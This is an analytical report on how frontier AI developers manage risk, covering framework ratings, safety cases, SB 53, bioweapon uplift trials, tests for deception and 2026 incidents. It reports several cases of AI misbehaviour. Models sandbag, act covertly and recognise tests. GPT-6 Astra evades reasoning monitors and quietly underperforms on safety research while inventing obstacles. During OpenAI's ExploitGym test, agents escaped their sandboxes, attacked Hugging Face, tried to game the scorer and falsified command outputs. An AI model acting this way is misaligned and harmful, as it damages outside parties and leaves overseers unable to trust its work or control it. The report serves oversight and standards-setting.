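The research organisation SaferAI has rated the frameworks of twelve companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria, all derived from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it covered the subject in exemplary detail. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores.

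The four groups of criteria count equally. Anthropic's scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, for example, average 34%, the highest result.

| | Finding risks | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
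| Median of the twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A hypothetical company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion (last row) would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries offer plenty of examples to copy. Even this company would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that companies need better methods there as well as better habits.

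The companies' frameworks have nearly the opposite weakness from ISO 31000. They usually name two to four particular hazards, such as weapons and cyberattacks, but no company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk nobody had yet identified. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, so most of the frameworks' thresholds rest on unstated judgements.

Developers treated deception unevenly. OpenAI tracked sandbagging as a separate category, and Google DeepMind addressed models that reason about how to get around oversight. Cohere excluded risks from autonomous models because it considered the research on them immature. Across the industry, safeguards against loss of control were mostly plans for research.

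SaferAI's ratings measure what companies write, which may differ from what they do. xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised in its framework, while another company might do careful work that it leaves out of its framework. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even if the threshold is too high. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Other raters have reached different results. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI assessed.

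The scores are low partly because the benchmark was designed to be demanding. But if the frameworks are meant to let outsiders hold companies to account, vague wording defeats that purpose, however good a company's private practice is.

### Which measures experts favour

Stelling and colleagues note that many of their criteria match practices that had broad support in a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues. Fifty-one experts from AI companies, universities and civil society responded to the survey, which covered 50 possible practices. Of these experts, 98% agreed that developers of the most advanced AI should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit models, restrict unsafe uses and use red teams.

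Such agreement helps a committee decide what to require. But the experts judged what developers should do, not how much each practice would reduce harm. A respondent could favour dangerous-capability tests while doubting that current tests work. The survey also took place before companies had much experience applying these practices to models that might recognise a test.

### Safety cases for AI models

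A safety case could show how the tests, thresholds and safeguards fit together. Developers have mainly proposed three arguments that a model is safe enough. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model cannot cause the harm. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause it and relies on safeguards to prevent it. In an alignment argument, the developer tries to show that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

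An inability argument works for uplift as long as the model is too weak to help, which gets harder to show with each generation. Once the company can't show this, it needs a control argument, supported by evidence about its filters and account checks. An alignment argument is of limited use, because a user with a believable story can get dangerous help even from a well-aligned model.

Deception can weaken all three arguments. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests, appears less capable than it is, and one that behaves well only in tests appears aligned. The control argument is weakened least, because the company can assume the worst about the model and check whether the safeguards would still hold. It still has to test those safeguards against a model that is genuinely trying to get past them.

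In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its draft guidelines covered technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

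Two months later, OpenAI made safety cases part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes controls at each stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The EU code requires lighter tests during development, but no full risk assessment until a model is about to go on the market. A model can deceive its developers long before that, so the review before staff use addresses a gap in the code.

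OpenAI still approves its own cases. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The groups' role resembles that of the railway assessor, but OpenAI takes part by choice, whereas a railway supplier needs the assessor's judgement to get its equipment approved.

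### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a risk management framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they know the most about the technology. It also gives public bodies some power to check. This is meant to produce the evidence for better laws later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

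The law specifies hazards but lets each developer choose its own capability thresholds. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or evade their developer's control. Developers must also report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their monitoring.

SB 53 relies on standards without making any of them compulsory. A company has to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into its framework. At present it could cite ISO/IEC 42001, which has no provisions specific to uplift. If INCITS finishes its standard, the same clause would cover a much more relevant one, with no change to the law.

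A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that wrote "We will pause training if the model raises a novice's chance by two points" could be fined for not pausing, whereas one that wrote "we will take appropriate measures" probably could not.

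METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published sample wording that companies can use as a template for a framework. The text is based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. It apparently comes close to meeting the law's demands, but METR says it does not believe the text "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A large developer that has trained even one such model needs a framework. But the duty to publish a report on each new model covers only models above that threshold, so an equally capable model trained with less computing would not need a report.

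A company that trained only efficient models could escape the law completely. Many such models would probably still exceed the EU's threshold.

The problem will grow if training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. A model with the same dangerous ability would then fall below California's threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to enact them.

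A compute threshold has one advantage over a capability threshold, which is that a company can estimate its computing use before training starts and a deceptive model cannot make that number look smaller. California could keep the compute threshold as a first filter and also cover any model that performs as well as those above it. Identifying those additional models would require capability tests, though, and a model might hide what it can do.

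### Who should write the rules

Ziosi and colleagues want to merge the methods of the risk standards with the specific hazards and triggers of the company frameworks. The EU code, which Marta Ziosi helped draft as a vice-chair, already does much of this. SaferAI's results support the idea, since each tradition is weak where the other is strong. But a merged approach would still lack a test for deception, which neither tradition has, and would not establish who sets the limit for uplift.

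The Frontier Model Forum favours a specialised standard. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, says in ANSI's announcement that the INCITS standard will make sure risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". The car industry's record gives some reason to doubt this, because its full standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction came ten years after researchers described the problem. The companies the standard would bind also know the most about the subject and can afford to send the most experts. INCITS has invited academics, officials and civil society to take part, but this will help only if enough of them accept.

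In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* argued that rapid progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with companies on the most urgent practices, which could later become formal standards, but it does not seek to make them mandatory. OpenAI similarly promises to work on voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs the Appia Foundation, which aims to make safety practices compatible across companies and countries.

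Starting with practice makes most sense for deception, because a committee writing a standard today would have no reliable test to put in it. The case is weaker for uplift, because companies already know how to run an uplift trial but lack an agreed limit and a reason to accept one that costs them sales.

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, argues that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, which is accountable to Parliament, rather than with companies or technical experts. The first of the ten gaps it finds in British policy is the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds, and others include the lack of any power to demand access to models or to halt a release. The committee praises AISI's research but points out that AISI is not a regulator and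 depends on companies' cooperation.

This follows Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning that accepting unproven software is a social and political decision. It also matches railway practice, where European specifications set the maximum rate for the main hazard and suppliers work out how to meet it. The people at risk from a weapon have no say in a company's risk criteria, but they can influence a government's by voting.

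The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, raised the subject with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read from a letter in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. If so, more new models would appear in each year spent developing practice than in the year before.

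The limit a government set would also determine how much testing companies have to do. If Parliament allowed a novice's chance of success to rise by only one percentage point, from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group, three times as many as in the earlier example. Companies would have to repeat the trial for every kind of weapon and every important new model. Ministers might prefer to prescribe safeguards, as aviation regulators do for some cabin equipment, and require a filter and identity checks on any model that passes a cheaper test of its knowledge.

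## Experiments on measuring uplift and deception

A cheaper test of a model's knowledge can replace a large trial only if the two lead to similar conclusions, and in 2025 they led to different ones. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But novices who used o3 and similar models in a laboratory finished the work no more often than novices who had only the internet.

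Every process standard requires the organisation to verify something, such as whether a safeguard works or a risk is within the company's limit. How well staff can do this depends on the tests they have. ISO/IEC's example of a stopping distance illustrates a good test. A machine that travels at 20 km/h and slows by 5 metres per second every second stops in about 3.1 metres. An engineer can measure this with a tape, get nearly the same result the next day and repeat the test after fitting new brake pads. A limit of 4 metres also has a clear meaning, because a machine that meets it won't reach anyone more than 4 metres away when the brakes come on.

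### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial of uplift ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work out for themselves how to do five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the researchers simplified some steps and supplied the equipment and materials. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

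The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of people without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the model group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

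This result does not prove that the models gave no uplift. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few people finished that the counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about ten percentage points in the completion rate to a rise of about seven. Company A, which set its limit at two points, could not tell from this trial whether the models exceeded it.

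Company A would need about 2,750 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 8.6%. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and at that rate a trial large enough to detect this rise would cost about $68 million. The real figure would be lower because many of the costs are fixed, but few companies would pay it for each new model.

A standard could already require a trial of this kind, with random assignment, assessors who do not know who is in which group, and a preregistered analysis plan, all of which an auditor can check. A committee would struggle to add a pass mark. If it allowed an increase of two points, for example, most trials that researchers could afford would be too small to show whether a model had passed.

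### The same models at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) used several of the same models and found a large effect. Participants solved biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer task each, either with or without models.

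Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

The study has weaknesses. Only ten people worked on six of the eight task sets, some participants had experience evaluating models, and a few found test questions online. But the whole interval lies far above 1, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

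The two results are compatible because the tasks required different skills. At a desk, novices could do well by copying a good answer from a model, and models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory, participants had to handle equipment, keep cells alive and notice when a model was wrong. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image to one. A desk test therefore mainly measures the information a model can provide, while the result of a laboratory trial also depends on whether people can use that information.

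The laboratory trial could still understate the danger, because its participants had four hours of training in using models and an attacker might practise for months or use better tools. It could also overstate the danger, because an attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

Both trials also tested models that are now about a year and a half old. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the laboratory trial, counted four frontier models that companies launched during the trial. The results appeared six months after it ended. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company concluded that the model did not reach its threshold for help with novel weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier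 models.

The laboratory trial took four people more than a year to set up, whereas a brake test takes minutes and can be repeated after every repair. METR therefore proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, with several models in each, and using quicker tests in between. A standard could adopt this schedule for models whose safeguards the developer can strengthen after release. It would work badly for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them if the next trial gives a worrying result.

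### A small trial that led to safeguards

Anthropic ran an uplift trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

According to Anthropic, the internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. All participants made critical errors. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each model group's score by the internet group's score, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

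Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out the need for stronger protection, known as AI Safety Level 3.

That caution was reasonable, because the ratio depends heavily on the score of the small internet group, which Anthropic gives as 25% with a margin of 13 percentage points. If the group had scored 22.5%, the uplift of Opus 4 would have been exactly 2.8. No model could have reached the upper mark of 5 in this trial, because with the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also set an alternative upper mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, no model could have reached it either, because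 perfect plans would have given a difference of only 0.75.

The trial was one of several reasons for the safeguards. Outside experts who questioned Opus 4 also reported more risk than with earlier models, and the model did better on virology tasks. Anthropic had decided to strengthen the protections on its next leading model before it knew whether it had to. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as a precaution and states that Anthropic had not determined whether the model required it.

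The main safeguard was a set of language models that monitor requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the protections, exempted some vetted users from them, and made the model harder to steal. Epoch AI, a research group, considers the existing tests weak evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still thinks Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests show the danger is plausible.

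Anthropic's decision suggests a way for a standard to use an imprecise test. The standard could require safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is below the limit, rather than only after a test shows that the model is dangerous. A developer with a small, inconclusive trial would then have to add the safeguards or pay for a better trial. Some of the burden would fall on scientists whose legitimate questions a filter blocks by mistake.

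A committee could not simply copy the figure of 2.8 into a standard. It came from Anthropic's own analysis of possible attacks. The company keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot check why 2.8 is low enough, whereas an engineer can explain why 4 metres is far enough. Anthropic also accepts that written plans are a much weaker guide to real attacks than laboratory work.

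### Whom to test, and against what

The developer of a model called Beam chose a different baseline, an existing model called Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used one of the two models to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Fewer of the plans made with Beam scored above zero, and the best Beam plan scored lower than the best Kimi K3 plan. The difference was not statistically significant.

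If a novice has a 1% chance of success with the internet and a 3% chance with either Beam or Kimi K3, Beam's uplift is two percentage points compared with the internet and zero compared with Kimi K3. A developer that reported only the comparison with Kimi K3 could release a dangerous model as long as a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one. A standard could require both comparisons, and could also specify the baseline, such as the internet without any AI tools.

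The choice of participants matters as much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself are more likely to use it to work faster and solve problems. A model could therefore give novices almost no uplift and still be very useful to a biology graduate. A developer that wanted to report low uplift could recruit the group least able to benefit.

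*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a label for studies because the term does not specify the design, the quantity to estimate or the direction of the effect. The table shows how much the four trials differ.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Internet | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
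| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Problems on a computer | Internet | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | A written plan | Internet | 2.53 times the score |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices | A written plan | Another model | Lower scores with Beam, not significant |

A standard that required companies only to "measure uplift" would allow any of these designs. If it also specified the participants, the task and the baseline, an auditor could compare results between companies.

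### Training models not to act covertly

Tests for deception need no human volunteers, so they are cheaper and a developer can run thousands of them. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI used such tests to study whether training could stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, describes teaching models to reason from written principles against covert action before they act.

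The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training examples and covered more than 180 environments in total. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and in 0.4% afterwards. For a smaller model, o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

The researchers could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement in these figures. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common and its absence made them more common.

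If, as in the earlier formula, the trained o3 acted covertly only when it did not recognise a test, then dividing 0.4% by the share of tests it did not recognise gives a rough estimate of its rate of covert action in those tests.

| Share of tests the trained model recognised | Covert actions in the tests it did not recognise |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97% | 13% |

Under this assumption, awareness alone could explain the fall from 13% only if the trained model recognised at least 97% of the tests. The training therefore probably had a real effect, but that effect could be much smaller in ordinary use than in the headline figures. These models also date from the first half of 2025.

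A standard could require developers to run tests like these, report how often the model mentioned being tested, and repeat them after each round of training. But a result of 0.4% would not show how often the model would act covertly in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote scenarios to tempt it and nobody knows how often users create similar situations. A brake test is easier to interpret because the engineer knows how fast the machine will travel.

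### Better scores from a more aware model

The problem was worse in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026. Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that references to being evaluated appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests more often than these references show. Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, doubted how much its tests could show.

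Astra's scores were much better than its predecessor's. One of OpenAI's new tests, which draws on the attack on Hugging Face in July, gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it is authorised to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The score alone cannot show whether Astra learned to respect the limits or recognised the test.

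OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But it also found that when researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it could. Most of the evidence of evasion came from these adversarial tests, so it shows more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do. A developer could therefore find that a model behaves better but would be harder to catch if it misbehaved. A standard should require developers to report both results, because a single score for "deception" would hide the second.

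OpenAI wrote its new test only after an incident showed that it needed one. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar experience with a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and then restored access. A standard could require developers to do this after every serious failure. The same failure would then be less likely to go unnoticed again, but developers would still not know which kind of failure to test for next.

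### The same task for two different purposes

OpenAI found a way to expose one form of deception without knowing in advance how well the model could perform. Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when asked to help with safety research. For *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable.

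Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was safety research and about 16% when it was capabilities research. Since the tasks were matched, a lack of ability does not explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors, which are supposed to catch such behaviour, mostly missed Astra's underperformance on safety research.

Astra's weaker work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, which could mislead researchers about its abilities. The gap in performance grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

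The same behaviour could distort a test for dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model completes 12% of a set of hazardous tasks. If a model could complete 16% but held back as much as Astra did, it would score 10%, and the developer would release it without the safeguards.

Matched tasks are well suited to a standard. If the items are independent, a developer needs only about 490 items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16%. Software can grade the tasks, and the developer can repeat the test after each change to the model. An auditor could check that the two versions of each task differed only in their stated purpose.

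The method detects only a difference between the two versions, so it would miss a model that held back equally in both. A model that recognised the experiment could make its results match. A committee would also have no basis for accepting a gap of one point but rejecting a gap of three.

Developers cannot count on their monitors to make up for these limits. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

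### What the testing institutes agree on

A committee looking for settled methods could start with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, completed in July 2026. It covers tests that software can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the NAAIMES document as guidance for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

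The institutes want evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to explain why the test measures it. Evaluators should then try different prompts and settings, because a model may have abilities that it does not show by default. They should tune the prompts and settings on one set of questions and report the score on another, so that the tuning does not inflate the score. As a starting point, the institutes suggest using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score.

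Evaluators should also run several trials of each question, report the uncertainty, and record whether the model's safeguards were on. If software grades the answers, people should check a representative sample. A standard could require all of this now, and an auditor could verify it from the records.

The agreement is much thinner on uplift and deception.

| What a standard would need | Position in the July 2026 document |
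|---|---|
| Methods for testing knowledge with question sets | Agreed |
| Reporting of settings, uncertainty and full records | Agreed |
| Reporting when a model mentions that it is being tested | Agreed |
| Measuring recognition that the model does not mention | An open research question |
| Trials of how much a model helps people | Out of scope, with a reference to separate guidance |
| Tests of what a model tends to do | Out of scope |
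| Tests of agents that carry out long tasks | Out of scope, with references to other guidance |
| How to interpret the results | Out of scope |

The institutes started with automated tests because these will probably be among the first that new outside evaluators run. They may cover the other subjects in later documents, and the AI Security Institute says the network will pay particular attention to agents next. But because the document leaves out interpretation, two laboratories could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

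They could also disagree about what to test. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that the institutes agreed evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but had no settled practice for doing so. For weapons uplift, the system includes the filter and the account checks. Testing the model alone shows how dangerous it would be if these safeguards failed, while testing the whole system shows how well they work.

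Evaluators also have to look for cheating, such as finding the answers online. UK AISI built a monitor to detect this and refined it several times, but treats the results as a minimum because the monitor may miss some cases. NAAIMES gives a similar warning about evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A standard that required evaluators to report detected cases would therefore give auditors only a lower limit on how often these behaviours occur, but they need an upper limit to judge a deceptive model.

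The French institute, a member of the network, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first identify which decision a test will inform and what results would change it. A standard could require developers to write both down before testing, so that they could not change the limit after seeing the score.

The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive material such as questions about weapons. Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because a model trained on them may score higher than it should. Brake tests don't have this problem, because brakes don't stop a car faster when the manufacturer has read the test procedure. A standards committee could publish the method and let government institutes keep the questions secret, but developers would then need those institutes' help to run the test.

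## Incidents of 2026 in organisations with risk processes

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can be dangerous, because testers often switch off its safeguards to see what it can do. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) attacked real organisations and people during two cybersecurity tests, one run by OpenAI and the other by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both testers had procedures for managing risk, so the cases give some evidence of how such procedures work when an unfamiliar hazard appears.

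### Who held a certificate

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025. Anthropic (2025) names Schellman Compliance as the certification body and describes the scope only as "our AI management system". The certificate's entry in a public register, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), dates from 21 October 2025.

OpenAI's certificate is harder to confirm. The company's *Security & privacy* page lists ISO 42001 among its accreditations and describes a management system "covering OpenAI's consumer and business AI products and models", but gives no date or certification body. *Product compliance status* (2026), an OpenAI table updated on 28 July, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, and the front page of the company's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certificates but not this one. However, StackPosture, a small independent tracker,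 recorded the certificate as verified on 10 June 2026, so OpenAI probably held it before the incident.

Other developers have certificates for particular products. Mastermind issued Microsoft one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Business Chat (Microsoft, 25 March 2025) and another for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Schellman certified the management of IBM's Granite models. IBM says the process took under three months and found no departures from the standard. An audit of that length leaves little time to repeat a large test of a model, such as the laboratory trial of uplift.

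The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, writes in an opinion article that these certificates confirm that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but do not guarantee that nobody can misuse its model. Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the elements of its certified system, but an auditor only has to check that the company does such testing.

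The stated scope of OpenAI's certificate is consumer and business products and models. It may not cover the research prototype that most of the agents in the incident ran on, because OpenAI never meant to release it. If it doesn't, OpenAI could have followed its certified procedures everywhere they applied and still had the incident.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had frontier safety frameworks at the time. AISI does not develop models for sale, but it had its own guidelines on sandboxes, the closed computing environments where testers run agents.

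### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. They had no direct internet access, but they could all download software from the same internal service.

The agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet through this service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the platform's live systems and downloaded private code.

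Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a method that worked for every task. But their written reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained this way. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to get around.

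The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had made a command appear to produce a result it had not produced. These were small trials, easy for a reader to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's figure unless the two examined different records. Auditors of management systems rely on records, so even unsuccessful attempts to falsify them are a concern.

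#### Was the hazard on a list?

OpenAI reports that its controls were meant to address "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" and poor visibility of what a model does on the network. It had therefore identified the general hazard of an agent reaching the internet. But it describes the coordination between agents as unexpected, which suggests that its staff had assessed what one agent might do but not what hundreds could do together.

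#### Who noticed?

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools noticed signs of trouble several times.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board's existence and significance |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using the service as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
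| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its data was safe. The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. If the agents had not attacked that infrastructure, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out what they had done elsewhere.

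#### Which step failed?

The technical controls failed first, when the agents found unknown flaws in a service that every sandbox depended on. The Cambrian line had a similar weakness, because the signallers' screen depended on the same software as the trains. The slow response to the warnings was easier to avoid than the technical failure. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating but let the test continue. After the outage, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found but did not deal with the agents' cooperation. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also presents the case as a problem of incident response.

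This account of the warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the official starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. Three investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

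OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. The evidence is therefore much better on what the agents did than on why OpenAI's staff did not stop them.

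#### Would a clause have helped?

ISO/IEC 42001 already has a generic clause for this situation, which requires an organisation to deal with any departure from the requirements, look for the cause, check for similar problems and review whether the correction worked. If OpenAI had applied this to the agents' messages after 27 June, as well as to the software flaw after 5 July, it would probably have stopped the test or separated the agents. This inference only partly supports the standard, because if OpenAI's certificate covered its research, the clause already applied and did not prevent the attack, and if it did not, the case doesn't test the clause.

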